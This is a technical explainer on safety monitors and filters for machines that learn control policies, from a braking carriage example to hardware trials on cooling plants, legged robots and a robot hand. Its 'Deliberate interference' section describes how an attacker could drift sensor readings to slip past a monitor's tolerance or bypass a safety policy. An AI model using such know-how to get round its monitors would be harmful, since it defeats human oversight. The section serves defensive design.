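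One remedy is to test the brakes at the start of each run, far from the stop, where a mismatch does no harm. The carriage could brake fully from 1 m/s for three cycles. Suppose the safety policy is based on braking of at least 1.8 m/s² and each speed reading may be off by up to 0.01 m/s. The measured speed would then drop by at least 0.52 m/s with brakes that meet this minimum and by at most 0.50 m/s with the worn ones, so the test would always expose the worn brakes. One cycle would not be enough, because the readings for good and worn brakes could overlap. The test cannot detect brakes that fail later in the run.

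### Watching the size of the disturbances

A model monitor's output is only yes or no, but a safety policy can react earlier if it tracks how close the measured disturbances come to the bound. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu et al., 2017) does this with a safety value function and a Gaussian process that estimates the disturbance in each state.

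Their disturbance bound runs from $d_-$ to $d_+$ and initially covers the true disturbance with a chosen probability, such as 95%. New measurements change the estimate to a mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The probability that the bound still holds in the current state is then

$$\lambda = \Phi\!\Big(\frac{d_+ - m}{s}\Big) - \Phi\!\Big(\frac{d_- - m}{s}\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\lambda$ falls below a threshold, the safety policy takes control, even when the machine is well inside its computed safe set.

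For example, the carriage's bound might allow acceleration errors from −0.2 to 0.2 m/s². If new data move the estimate to −0.15 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.08 m/s², the estimate is still inside the bound, but $\lambda$ falls to 73%. With a threshold of 80%, the carriage would retreat before there was enough evidence to conclude that the model was wrong.

Fisac and colleagues tested this on a small quadrotor that was learning to follow a changing height. The safety policy allowed for disturbances of up to 2 m/s² in either direction. After about 45 seconds, the team switched on a fan on the floor, which disturbed the quadrotor more the lower it flew. The quadrotor repeatedly struck the ground without the check, but with it, the safety policy detected the mismatch and kept the quadrotor out of the disturbed air for the rest of the flight.

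The comparison shows one flight of each kind, and the check worked partly because the wind strengthened gradually towards the floor, which gave some warning. A disturbance that appears at full strength gives none. The formula also covers only the current state. A stronger version calculates the probability that the bound holds throughout a region around the machine, but Fisac and colleagues report that existing numerical methods can handle only about 25 points at once.

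### What the machine does when the model is wrong

A monitor is useful only if the machine has a sensible response to an alarm. ModelPlex switches to a fail-safe action, which Mitsch and Platzer can prove safe only if the machine's deviation from the model is bounded. Without a bound, switching is only the earliest available way to try to limit the harm. On the carriage, the fail-safe action also depends on the brakes that caused the alarm.

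Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor moves towards states with a higher safety value and returns control to the learner when confidence in its model recovers. That suits a local problem such as a draught, but not worn brakes. The carriage's motion matches the model again as soon as it stops braking, so an automatic return would give control back to the learner with the fault still present. A carriage that has failed a brake check should remain stopped until someone has measured its brakes.

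In Fulton and Platzer's *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, the learner may choose only actions that the controller monitor permits while the last observed step fits the model. When a step does not fit, the learner may choose any action, on the grounds that the proof no longer shows which actions are safe.

They tested this in a simple simulation of one car following another. In half of the tests, the simulator matched the model. In the others, it moved the cars two units closer together with a probability of 5%. The table shows how the policies performed from 12,848 starting states after 100,000 training steps.

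| Training | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors, model correct | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Ordinary, model correct | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With monitors, disturbed | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Ordinary, disturbed | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors prevented almost all crashes, but the resulting policies lost the car ahead in runs from 96% of starting states. A variant that rewarded the learner for returning to behaviour that fit the model had slightly fewer crashes under the strongest disturbances, 34 compared with 41.

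Lifting all restrictions is a poor response to worn brakes, because an action that is unsafe with strong brakes is even less safe with weak ones. It makes more sense if the model might have the effects of the commands reversed. If the motor is wired backwards, for instance, the "braking" command speeds the carriage up and the forbidden command would stop it.

*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that its method, unlike Fulton and Platzer's, does not combine a controller monitor with a model monitor. A controller monitor alone cannot detect worn brakes, because it only compares each command with the rule.

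### Widening the safe set from data

The same measurements can also show that a safety policy is too cautious. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with several models, each with its own safety proof. The learner may take an action only if it is safe under every model that the data have not yet refuted. When the data refute a model, the restrictions that only that model imposed are lifted.

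For the carriage at 1.10 m and 1.8 m/s, the list might contain three possible braking strengths:

| Braking in the model | Largest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|
| 2.0 m/s² | 1.12 m/s² |
| 1.8 m/s² | 0.19 m/s² |
| 1.6 m/s² | −0.80 m/s² |

While all three models remain, the carriage must brake at 0.8 m/s² or more. If the brake test shows a drop of 0.60 m/s over three cycles, the true braking is between 1.93 and 2.07 m/s². This rules out the two weaker models, and the minimum rises to 1.12 m/s².

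Fulton and Platzer prove that the machine stays safe if one of the models on the original list is accurate. Their learner can also rule out inaccurate models faster by choosing safe actions for which the models predict different results. In a car-following simulation with an unknown error in the acceleration, it had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, while their earlier method had 204. It also earned more reward.

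The proof does not cover the case where every model on the list is wrong. If the brakes actually decelerate the machine at 1.4 m/s², the data would eventually rule out all three models. The published algorithm permits any action that is safe under all remaining models, and when none remain, every action meets that condition. The designer must therefore make the machine stop when the list is empty.

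Wear causes another problem, because a refuted model never returns to the list. The 1.6 m/s² model is refuted when the brakes are new, but it may be the correct one a year later. For tasks with several stages, Fulton and Platzer describe a version that restores the full list at each new stage. Restoring the list at the start of every run would make the carriage repeat its brake test, but it would also have to drive cautiously for part of each run.

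Fisac and colleagues widened a quadrotor's safe set during a real flight. The quadrotor began with a cautious disturbance bound of 1.5 m/s² in either direction. After 10 seconds of flight, the computer took about two seconds to calculate a new bound and safe set from the data. The new set was too large because the estimate relied on too little data. The quadrotor soon measured disturbances near the edge of the new bound, and the confidence check kept it away from the floor. A third set, based on 20 seconds of data, was larger than the original but smaller than the faulty one, and the quadrotor then followed its target without further alarms.

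More data do not always correct a bad bound. Schoellig and colleagues warn that one common method, Bayesian linear regression, becomes overconfident if the designer chooses the wrong form of equation. For example, more trials with cold brakes would only make a wrong estimate for hot brakes look more certain.

### Which changes need a new proof

Retraining the task policy does not affect the proof of the carriage's braking rule, but it can invalidate a safety critic or trial results that depended on the old task policy. Changing the safety policy requires a new proof because its safe set may be different.

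The new proof can be provided in several ways. Feng and colleagues prove a whole family of safety policies in advance, then use new measurements only to select one of them. Fulton and Platzer's 2019 method changes the equations, the control rule and the steps of the proof together, and a theorem prover then checks the result. They recommend doing this before the machine runs because it takes a lot of computation. Fisac and colleagues recompute the safety value function. This covers the mathematics, but the new disturbance bound must still be confirmed in flight.

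Enlarging the safe set can wait until the carriage is at rest, when a mistake is easiest to correct. Shrinking it should happen at once, but the carriage may already be outside the smaller set. For example, if a test shows that the carriage can brake at only 1.4 m/s² when it is 1.10 m from the stop and moving at 1.8 m/s, it needs 1.16 m to brake and can no longer avoid a collision.

### Late commands and faulty sensors

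A model monitor that checks the clock can detect a late command, but not if the computer running it has frozen. The usual remedy is a watchdog, a separate timer that applies the brakes if no new command arrives in time. The designer then uses the watchdog's limit as the cycle time in the proof. With a limit of 0.12 s instead of 0.1 s, a carriage moving at 1.8 m/s needs 1.27 m of room instead of 1.19 m before it may accelerate, but the proof no longer depends on the main computer's speed. A drone has no brakes to apply, so its watchdog must start a second controller that can land it.

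Sensor faults are easy to detect when they contradict the model. If the position reading freezes while the carriage moves at 1.8 m/s, it is 18 cm wrong after one cycle. A slow drift is harder to detect. If the monitor tolerates errors of 5 mm per cycle and the reading drifts by 1 mm per cycle, every step passes the check, but after ten seconds the carriage is 10 cm closer to the stop than the reading shows. Comparing readings over a longer period helps only if the monitor has another source of position information.

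The safety policy can allow for sensor errors up to a known size by replacing the single state with the set of states that the readings allow, as Hsu and colleagues describe. If the carriage's position may be wrong by 1 cm and its speed by 0.05 m/s, the worst case is 1.09 m and 1.85 m/s, and the largest permitted acceleration falls from 1.12 to 0.50 m/s². This protects against ordinary inaccuracy, but a broken sensor's error can exceed any bound small enough to leave the carriage useful.

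### States with no safe action

When a disturbance exceeds its bound, the machine can leave the safe set, and there may be no safe action left. The safety policy still needs a rule for this case. For the carriage, the rule is full braking, which can't prevent the collision in the opening example but reduces the impact speed from 1.91 to 0.86 m/s, removing 80% of the kinetic energy. A spring or rubber buffer designed for the remaining 20% would protect the machine without any computation, but only where one is installed.

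The method of So and colleagues limits the total disturbance instead of its size at each moment. It uses a barrier condition to prevent chatter, but the safety policy still has to switch to a backup controller when the solver finds no permitted action. Another version always has a permitted action until the total disturbance reaches the limit, provided the computer keeps a running total.

That total is hard to measure. If each speed reading may be wrong by 0.01 m/s, the apparent disturbance in one cycle may be up to 0.02 m/s even in still air. A budget of 0.5 m/s could then run out after 25 cycles without any real disturbance. Subtracting an allowance for noise avoids this, but it also hides small real disturbances that add up.

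Two limits can also conflict even when either could be met alone. Suppose the carriage brakes with its motor, which is so hot that braking harder than 1.2 m/s² would damage it. At 1.8 m/s the carriage then needs 1.35 m to stop but has only 1.10 m, so it cannot both protect the motor and avoid the end stop.

The best remedy is to calculate the safe set for both limits together, so that the carriage slows down before the motor gets too hot. This adds temperature to the state, which makes any grid used for the calculation much larger. The designer should also decide in advance which limit gives way if the two still conflict. Burning out the motor is usually better than injuring a person, but a solver that minimises the total violation may protect the motor instead if the designer has scaled the limits badly.

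### Hazards that nobody listed

A model monitor may detect some failures that are missing from the failure set. For example, if a trailing cable catches on the rail, the carriage slows unexpectedly and the monitor raises an alarm. But the monitor raises no alarm if the moving carriage creates a gap where someone could trap a finger, because the carriage still moves as the model predicts.

Hsu and colleagues recommend stating the conditions under which a guarantee applies, which engineers call the operational design domain. For the carriage, these might include the maximum load, a temperature range and a rule that nobody stands beside the rail. A scale or a light barrier can check some of these conditions automatically. This reduces surprises, but only for conditions that the designer thought to write down. People therefore need to watch the early runs, record near misses and revise the hazard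 analysis when they see something new.

### What a rising intervention rate means

A rise in interventions can have several causes. The task policy may be proposing riskier actions, the machine may have worn, or an update may have reduced the safe set. Counting each monitor's alarms separately helps to distinguish these causes. If more commands are blocked but model violations have not changed, this suggests that the task policy has become riskier or a rule has become stricter. According to Mitsch and Platzer, frequent model violations show that the model needs revision.

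High intervention rates also slow learning. In another of Fisac and colleagues' flights, a quadrotor started in mid-air with an untrained controller and immediately fell. The safety policy applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. For about the next half-minute, the policy intervened so often that the learner gathered little useful data about its own commands. The learner climbed at about 40 seconds and was roughly following its target by 60 seconds.

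The designer can pause training to investigate when the intervention rate passes a limit. A fixed limit is hard to choose because an untrained policy causes many interventions, and a new task may do the same. A falling rate doesn't prove safety, because the task policy may have learned to propose safe actions or may have found unsafe ones that the safety policy fails to block.

### Deliberate interference

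The discussion so far assumes that faults are accidental. But an attacker might also interfere with what a safety policy depends on, which is accurate sensor readings (within a stated error), recent readings, and a motor that receives the commands the policy sends. Mitsch and Platzer's 2018 proofs cover sensor errors within the stated bounds, whatever their cause, but not larger errors.

Monitors make crude interference harder, because a sudden jump in position contradicts the model. But an attacker who changes the reading slowly can stay within the monitor's tolerance, just as a drifting sensor can. An attacker who controls all the readings can report a motion that fits the model perfectly while the carriage does something else, and no check that uses only those readings can detect this.

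A second, independent sensor can guard against false readings. Suppose the carriage measures its distance from the stop with a laser and also by counting the turns of its wheels, and each method is accurate to 1 cm. If the safety policy always uses the smaller distance, it never overestimates the room by more than 1 cm as long as one sensor is working correctly. An attacker can still stop the carriage by making one sensor report a very short distance. This is only a nuisance for a carriage but may be dangerous for a vehicle in traffic. The sensors must also be independent, since two lasers of the same type may both fail in dust. Wheel counters also lose accuracy when the wheels slip.

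A safety policy can also fail if it runs on the same computer as the learner, because a faulty or altered training program may overwrite it or leave it too little processing time. An attacker who can insert commands between the safety policy and the motor bypasses the policy. It is safer to run the policy on a separate processor directly before the motor, with its own sensor connections, and to have it accept only proposed actions from the learner's computer. The two processors still share the carriage's brakes and often its power supply, so separating them does not protect against faults in the brakes or a shared power supply.

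False measurements could also cause a safety policy that updates itself to enlarge its safe set. If an attacker makes the brakes appear stronger than they are, the carriage will accelerate where it should be slowing down, even after the false readings have stopped. The designer can prevent the worst outcomes by setting an outer limit that no measurement can change, such as never assuming more than 1.8 m/s² of braking. The carriage then can't make use of brakes that are stronger than the limit, and the limit becomes unsafe if the brakes wear below it.

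## What have trials on real machines shown?

Most results so far come from simulation. Trials on real machines range from a laboratory rig with a single joint to cooling plants that a learned controller ran for months. They differ in what counted as a failure, and in some, the learning had finished before the machine moved.

### Data-centre cooling

Cooling plants suit early trials because they change slowly and already have a working controller to fall back on. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a system that directly controls the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes it reads thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The system picks the settings with the lowest predicted use among those that meet the safety constraints.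 It has eight safety mechanisms:

1. It estimates its confidence in each action and discards the doubtful ones.
2. It checks the chosen action against the operators' constraints, and the data centre's own control system then checks it against a second set.
3. The cloud system and the plant stay in constant communication.
4. A monitor watches for violations.
5. After a violation, control passes automatically to a neutral state.
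6. These transfers are gradual, to avoid sudden changes.
7. The plant's ordinary rules serve as the backup controller.
8. A human operator can override the system at any time.

The first two mechanisms block actions in advance, while the fourth and fifth respond only after a violation. That would be too late for the carriage, but it can work in a plant where temperatures take minutes to drift.

At launch, the plants used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than before, and after nine months they used about 30% less. Over roughly the same period, the training data grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million. The savings were measured against the plants' own past performance, so other changes made in those months may account for part of them. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the system broke a constraint or how often a safety mechanism intervened. They say the system is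 deliberately limited to a narrow range of settings, which reduces the energy savings somewhat.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because no public primary source rules out ordinary predictive control. The team behind Google's later trials says its reinforcement learning algorithm is similar to the one used in the data centres, which suggests the disagreement is mostly about definitions.

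### Cooling in commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports the later trials, which had a better comparison. The researchers worked with the building-management company Trane on two chiller plants, which cool the water that circulates through large buildings. One plant served part of a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

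The team and the building managers defined 59 constraints on the settings and 24 on sensor readings such as temperatures and flow rates. Every five minutes, the safety policy sampled 100,000 combinations of settings that met the first group. Several neural networks then predicted the energy use and the constrained readings for each combination. The policy kept a combination only if

$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$$

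for every constrained reading, where $\mu$ is the average of the networks' predictions, $\sigma$ measures how much they disagree, $\alpha$ sets the caution and $u$ is the limit. From what remained, the learner usually chose the lowest predicted energy use and occasionally explored. If nothing remained, the plant's rule-based controller took over. The constraints on settings therefore held by construction, but those on readings held only if the predictions were right.

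At first, the networks often predicted from the state alone, regardless of the action, because the historical data came from the rule-based controller, which nearly always used the same settings. A safety check based on such a network gives the same result for every action in a given state. The networks' average error did not reveal the problem, because their predictions were accurate for the actions in the data. Luo and colleagues found it by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. They then redesigned the networks' inputs and favoured training data collected while the learner was in control.

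The team had no accurate simulator, so the learner trained on the plants themselves. The team retrained the networks every day, although a day of readings at five-minute intervals adds only 288 examples. Each trial lasted three months, with the learner and the rule-based controller running the plant on alternate days. The learner therefore ran each site for about 45 days and made about 13,000 decisions there. To compare the two controllers, the team excluded the two hours after each handover and used only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

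The learner used 9% less energy than the rule-based controllers on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use complex. The engineers had tuned those controllers beforehand, so savings at an ordinary plant might be larger. The advantage shrank in hot weather and under heavy loads, when the equipment was near capacity and the learner had fewer choices.

The learner sometimes broke constraints on readings, but it met them most of the time, at a rate comparable to the rule-based controller's. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and the engineers had to revise them. Sometimes the constraints on settings conflicted and left no permitted action. The trials therefore support the claim that the learner is about as safe as existing practice on a machine where small violations are tolerable. The 2026 survey still describes the evidence as two field experiments rather than a broad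 and lasting rollout.

### A four-legged robot that learned on hardware

A walking robot has much less time to recover from a bad action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial at Google in which a four-legged robot learned three tasks: walking with less energy, walking with its left and right feet close together, and balancing on two diagonally opposite feet.

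A fall counted as a failure. The safety policy monitored the robot's state instead of checking each action the learner proposed. Its trigger set contained states in which the robot was close to falling but could still recover, for example with its body too low or too tilted. When the robot entered this set, a separately trained recovery policy took over. It returned control only when a simplified model predicted that the learner's next actions would keep the robot out of the trigger set for a fixed number of steps. Without this condition, control could pass back and forth between the two policies, which would slow learning.

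The learner recorded its own proposals and received a penalty whenever the recovery policy acted. The learner chose foot placements and gait features such as step frequency, while a conventional predictive controller calculated the motor torques. Some of the robot's stability therefore came from that controller.

Yang (2022), in *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*, gives the results by task.

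| Task | Learning began | Falls | Use of the recovery policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient walking | on the robot | 0 | from 20% to almost 0% | 34% more energy-efficient |
| Narrow walking | on the robot | 0 | decreased | feet 41% closer together |
| Two-leg balance | in simulation | 4 | from 82.5% to 67.5% | up to four jumps in balance, up from one |

The hardware trials lasted 115 minutes in total. After each two-leg balancing episode, the robot walked back to its starting position, so nobody had to reset it. That makes long unattended runs more practical. The robot fell four times, or once every 29 minutes on average, but all four falls occurred in the hardest task. Even at the end of that task, the recovery policy was in control about two thirds of the time.

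The team based its first trigger set on the positions where the feet could still land in time to prevent a fall. It then adjusted the set on the real robot while a random policy proposed actions. This tuning was itself a hardware trial, so a full account of the risk has to include any falls it caused.

Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on how much an inaccurate model can worsen the robot's tracking of a safe path. The bound does not apply to the number of falls, and it assumes linear equations of motion. A walking robot's motion is not linear, which they list as a limitation.

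### Predicting whether a humanoid can recover

In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) address a similar question for the Unitree G1 humanoid. They train a network to predict, from the robot's state, whether a fixed balancing policy could bring it to a stable standstill within three seconds. The safety policy switches to the balancing policy if the predicted outcome is poor or the prediction is too uncertain.

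Ordinary walking produces few examples of near-falls, so the team trained a second policy to push the simulated robot into unfamiliar states, then trained the network on the outcomes. In one training run, the share of recoverable states that the network correctly identified after strong pushes rose from 67% to 89%.

All the failure rates come from simulation, with 4,096 runs for each setting. When random pushes lasted up to 0.3 seconds, 12.2% of runs ended in a fall without the monitor and 8.9% with it. The balancing policy took over in 20.2% of runs. The monitor gave a warning before every fall but reduced falls by only about a quarter, so better warnings alone would not have prevented the rest. In another test, the team degraded the walking policy with sensor noise and blackouts. With no pushes, using the monitor reduced falls from 35.0% to 10.6% of runs, but the balancing policy took over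 in 93.3% of runs, so the robot did little of its walking task.

Feng and colleagues also demonstrated the monitor on a real G1. They expect fewer failures on hardware than in their harsh simulation, provided that the real robot stays within the range of conditions they simulated, but they have no failure statistics from hardware to support this. The earlier *CBF-RL* tests on the same model of robot included no success rates either.

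### A racing car, a single joint and a soft arm

Letting a learner explore is cheaper on small machines. F1TENTH is a platform for research on autonomous racing with small-scale cars. *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap* (2022) presents a safety policy, called a supervisor, that lets the learner train on the physical car. The supervisor calculates the next state from the current state and the proposed action, then checks whether that next state is in a set of safe states. If not, a conventional controller steers the car towards the centre line of the track.

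After training, the researchers removed the supervisor to show that the task policy had learned to drive safely by itself. This is a useful test of the task policy, though not of the supervisor. It is also demanding, since some policies in the drone and point-robot experiments performed badly without their safety policies.

The survey *Unifying F1TENTH Autonomous Racing* (2024) reports that supervisors of this kind have allowed many learned racing controllers to run on physical cars. It adds that accurately separating safe from unsafe actions is difficult when the car must perform well. A fast lap uses most of the available grip and track width, so even a slightly cautious safety policy blocks necessary actions.

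In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026) trained a learner on a laboratory machine with one joint. Before training, a predictive controller computes which combinations of state and action are safe. During training and use, the safety policy projects each action the learner proposes onto this set, so no solver has to plan a safe path in every cycle.

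The learner explored successfully on the hardware, and its policy converged. The guarantee depends on the mathematical model behind the precomputed set. The method suits a single joint particularly well because the set then has only three main variables: angle, speed and motor command. The set for a six-joint arm would have 18, which would bring back the scaling problem of a grid.

Some machines can learn without a separate check on each state. In *Data-Driven Precision Control of Soft Helicoid Robots* (2026), a flexible robot shaped like an elephant's trunk learned to follow smooth ten-second paths. The main danger was that an abrupt movement would break it. The researchers therefore made the control inputs change continuously and used the reward to penalise rapid changes.

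The robot trained directly on hardware with PPO, the algorithm used in several of the earlier experiments. After two hours, its tracking error was below a threshold based on a 3 cm position uncertainty, and after two more, its movements were less jittery. Four hours is enough for at most 1,440 ten-second episodes. Limiting how inputs change is a simple precaution for a machine that breaks when it jerks, but it would not protect the carriage, which can hit its end stop while accelerating smoothly.

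### A robot hand with an adjustable safety policy

The most detailed hardware results come from Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*. A robot hand with 16 joints had to move an object to a series of target positions and orientations without dropping it. The object counted as dropped whenever it was more than 30 cm from the base of the hand.

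The task policy and the safety policy both learned in simulation. The safety policy does not sort actions into safe and unsafe ones. It adds a correction $\delta$ to every proposed action and, until the object falls, earns a reward at each step of

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + w\,\|\delta\|^2/16}.$$

The weight $w$ sets the penalty for correcting an action. With $w = 0.5$, changing every joint's command by a fifth of its limit reduces that step's reward by about 2%. With $w = 0$, the safety policy can change actions by any amount without penalty. The network was trained with values of $w$ from 0 to 2 and takes $w$ as an input, so an operator can adjust the policy's caution without retraining.

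The hardware test covered 4,800 goals in 13.3 hours, with four objects and six wrist orientations. Each run had 50 goals and lasted 500 seconds. Either a motion-capture system or a depth camera on the wrist located the object. Each row of the table covers 1,200 goals. In the last column, a run without a drop counts as 500 seconds.

| Sensor | Safety policy | Goals reached | Drops | Average time to first drop |
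|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion capture | off | 95.2% | 16 | 334 s |
| Motion capture | on | 91.5% | 4 | 465 s |
| Depth camera | off | 71.8% | 88 | 228 s |
| Depth camera | on | 66.7% | 46 | 354 s |

With motion capture, the safety policy reduced drops from 16 to 4 and lowered the share of goals reached by 3.7 percentage points. If the policy had no effect and drops were independent, a split at least this uneven would have about a 1% chance. The typical correction was between 7% and 15% of the action limit, depending on the object and sensor.

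With the camera, the result depended heavily on the object. The number of drops decreased only from 51 to 40 for the wineglass, but from 37 to 6 for the other three objects combined. Camera-based estimates of the wineglass's position were sometimes much less accurate on the real hand than in simulation, and the safety policy relied on the same images as the task policy.

Chuang and colleagues observed that many drops began with a sudden slip from a grasp that looked stable. This may explain why small, constant corrections compared well with safety critics, which must detect a dangerous action before they intervene. In a simulated test with a rubber duck, the correcting policy reached 91.3% of goals and dropped the duck in 4.5%. A learned barrier condition had a similar drop rate of 4.8% but reached only 82.0% of goals. A policy that switched to a backup at the last moment reached 79.3% and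 dropped the duck in 8.2%.

The safety policy was less reliable outside the conditions it had trained for. When the arm swung the hand around, the hand kept hold of the object in 38 of 40 trials with the safety policy and 32 without it. But when the hand had to pick up a rubber duck and place it upright, the success rate fell from 7 in 10 to 3 in 10 with the safety policy. Neither policy had been trained to pick objects up.

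### Where the learning took place

The table compares the trials on three of the points that differ most.

| Machine | What counted as unsafe | What the safety policy did | Learning on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre cooling | breaking an operating limit | discarded actions, with plant rules as backup | yes |
| Two chiller plants | breaking any of 83 limits | discarded actions, with plant rules as backup | yes |
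| Four-legged robot | falling | switched to a recovery policy | yes, after simulation for one task |
| Humanoid | falling | switched to a balancing policy | no |
| Small racing car | leaving a set of safe states | steered towards the centre line | yes |
| One-joint testbed | breaking a limit, or being certain to | applied the closest safe action | yes |
| Soft trunk | abrupt movements that could break it | none, but inputs changed continuously | yes |
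| Robot hand | dropping the object | corrected every action | no |

Six of the eight trials involved learning on the machine, but these trials are not a representative sample of the field. The humanoid and the hand, which have the most joints, ran only policies trained in simulation, and so did the Crazyflie drone in its real flights.

Most of the machines that learned during physical trials had a reliable fallback that could take over from the learning policy. A chiller plant can return to its previous control rules, and a small car can steer back to the middle of the track. A robot hand holding a wineglass upside down has no such fallback, because the glass may slip even if the hand stays still.

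### What the proofs and the running times support

The strongest formal claim is for the one-joint testbed, where a precomputed set of safe actions covers both training and use. The supervisor on the racing car relies on a set of safe states, and it protects the car only as well as it predicts the car's next state. In the commercial cooling trials, only the constraints on settings were certain to hold. The humanoid and hand policies are neural networks with measured failure rates and no guarantee.

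Without a proof, the length of a trial limits how low a failure rate it can establish. With motion capture and the safety policy on, the hand never dropped the lightbulb in 300 goals. By the earlier calculation for trials without failures, the true rate could still be as high as one drop per 100 goals. Even if the four-legged robot had not fallen in its 115 minutes, its true rate could have been as high as one fall every 38 minutes.

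The efficient-walking robot hardly needed its recovery policy by the end of its trial, so the last part of the trial barely tested that policy. The cooling trials ran for much longer, but both took place between the warm and cool seasons, so neither tested the learner through a full summer.
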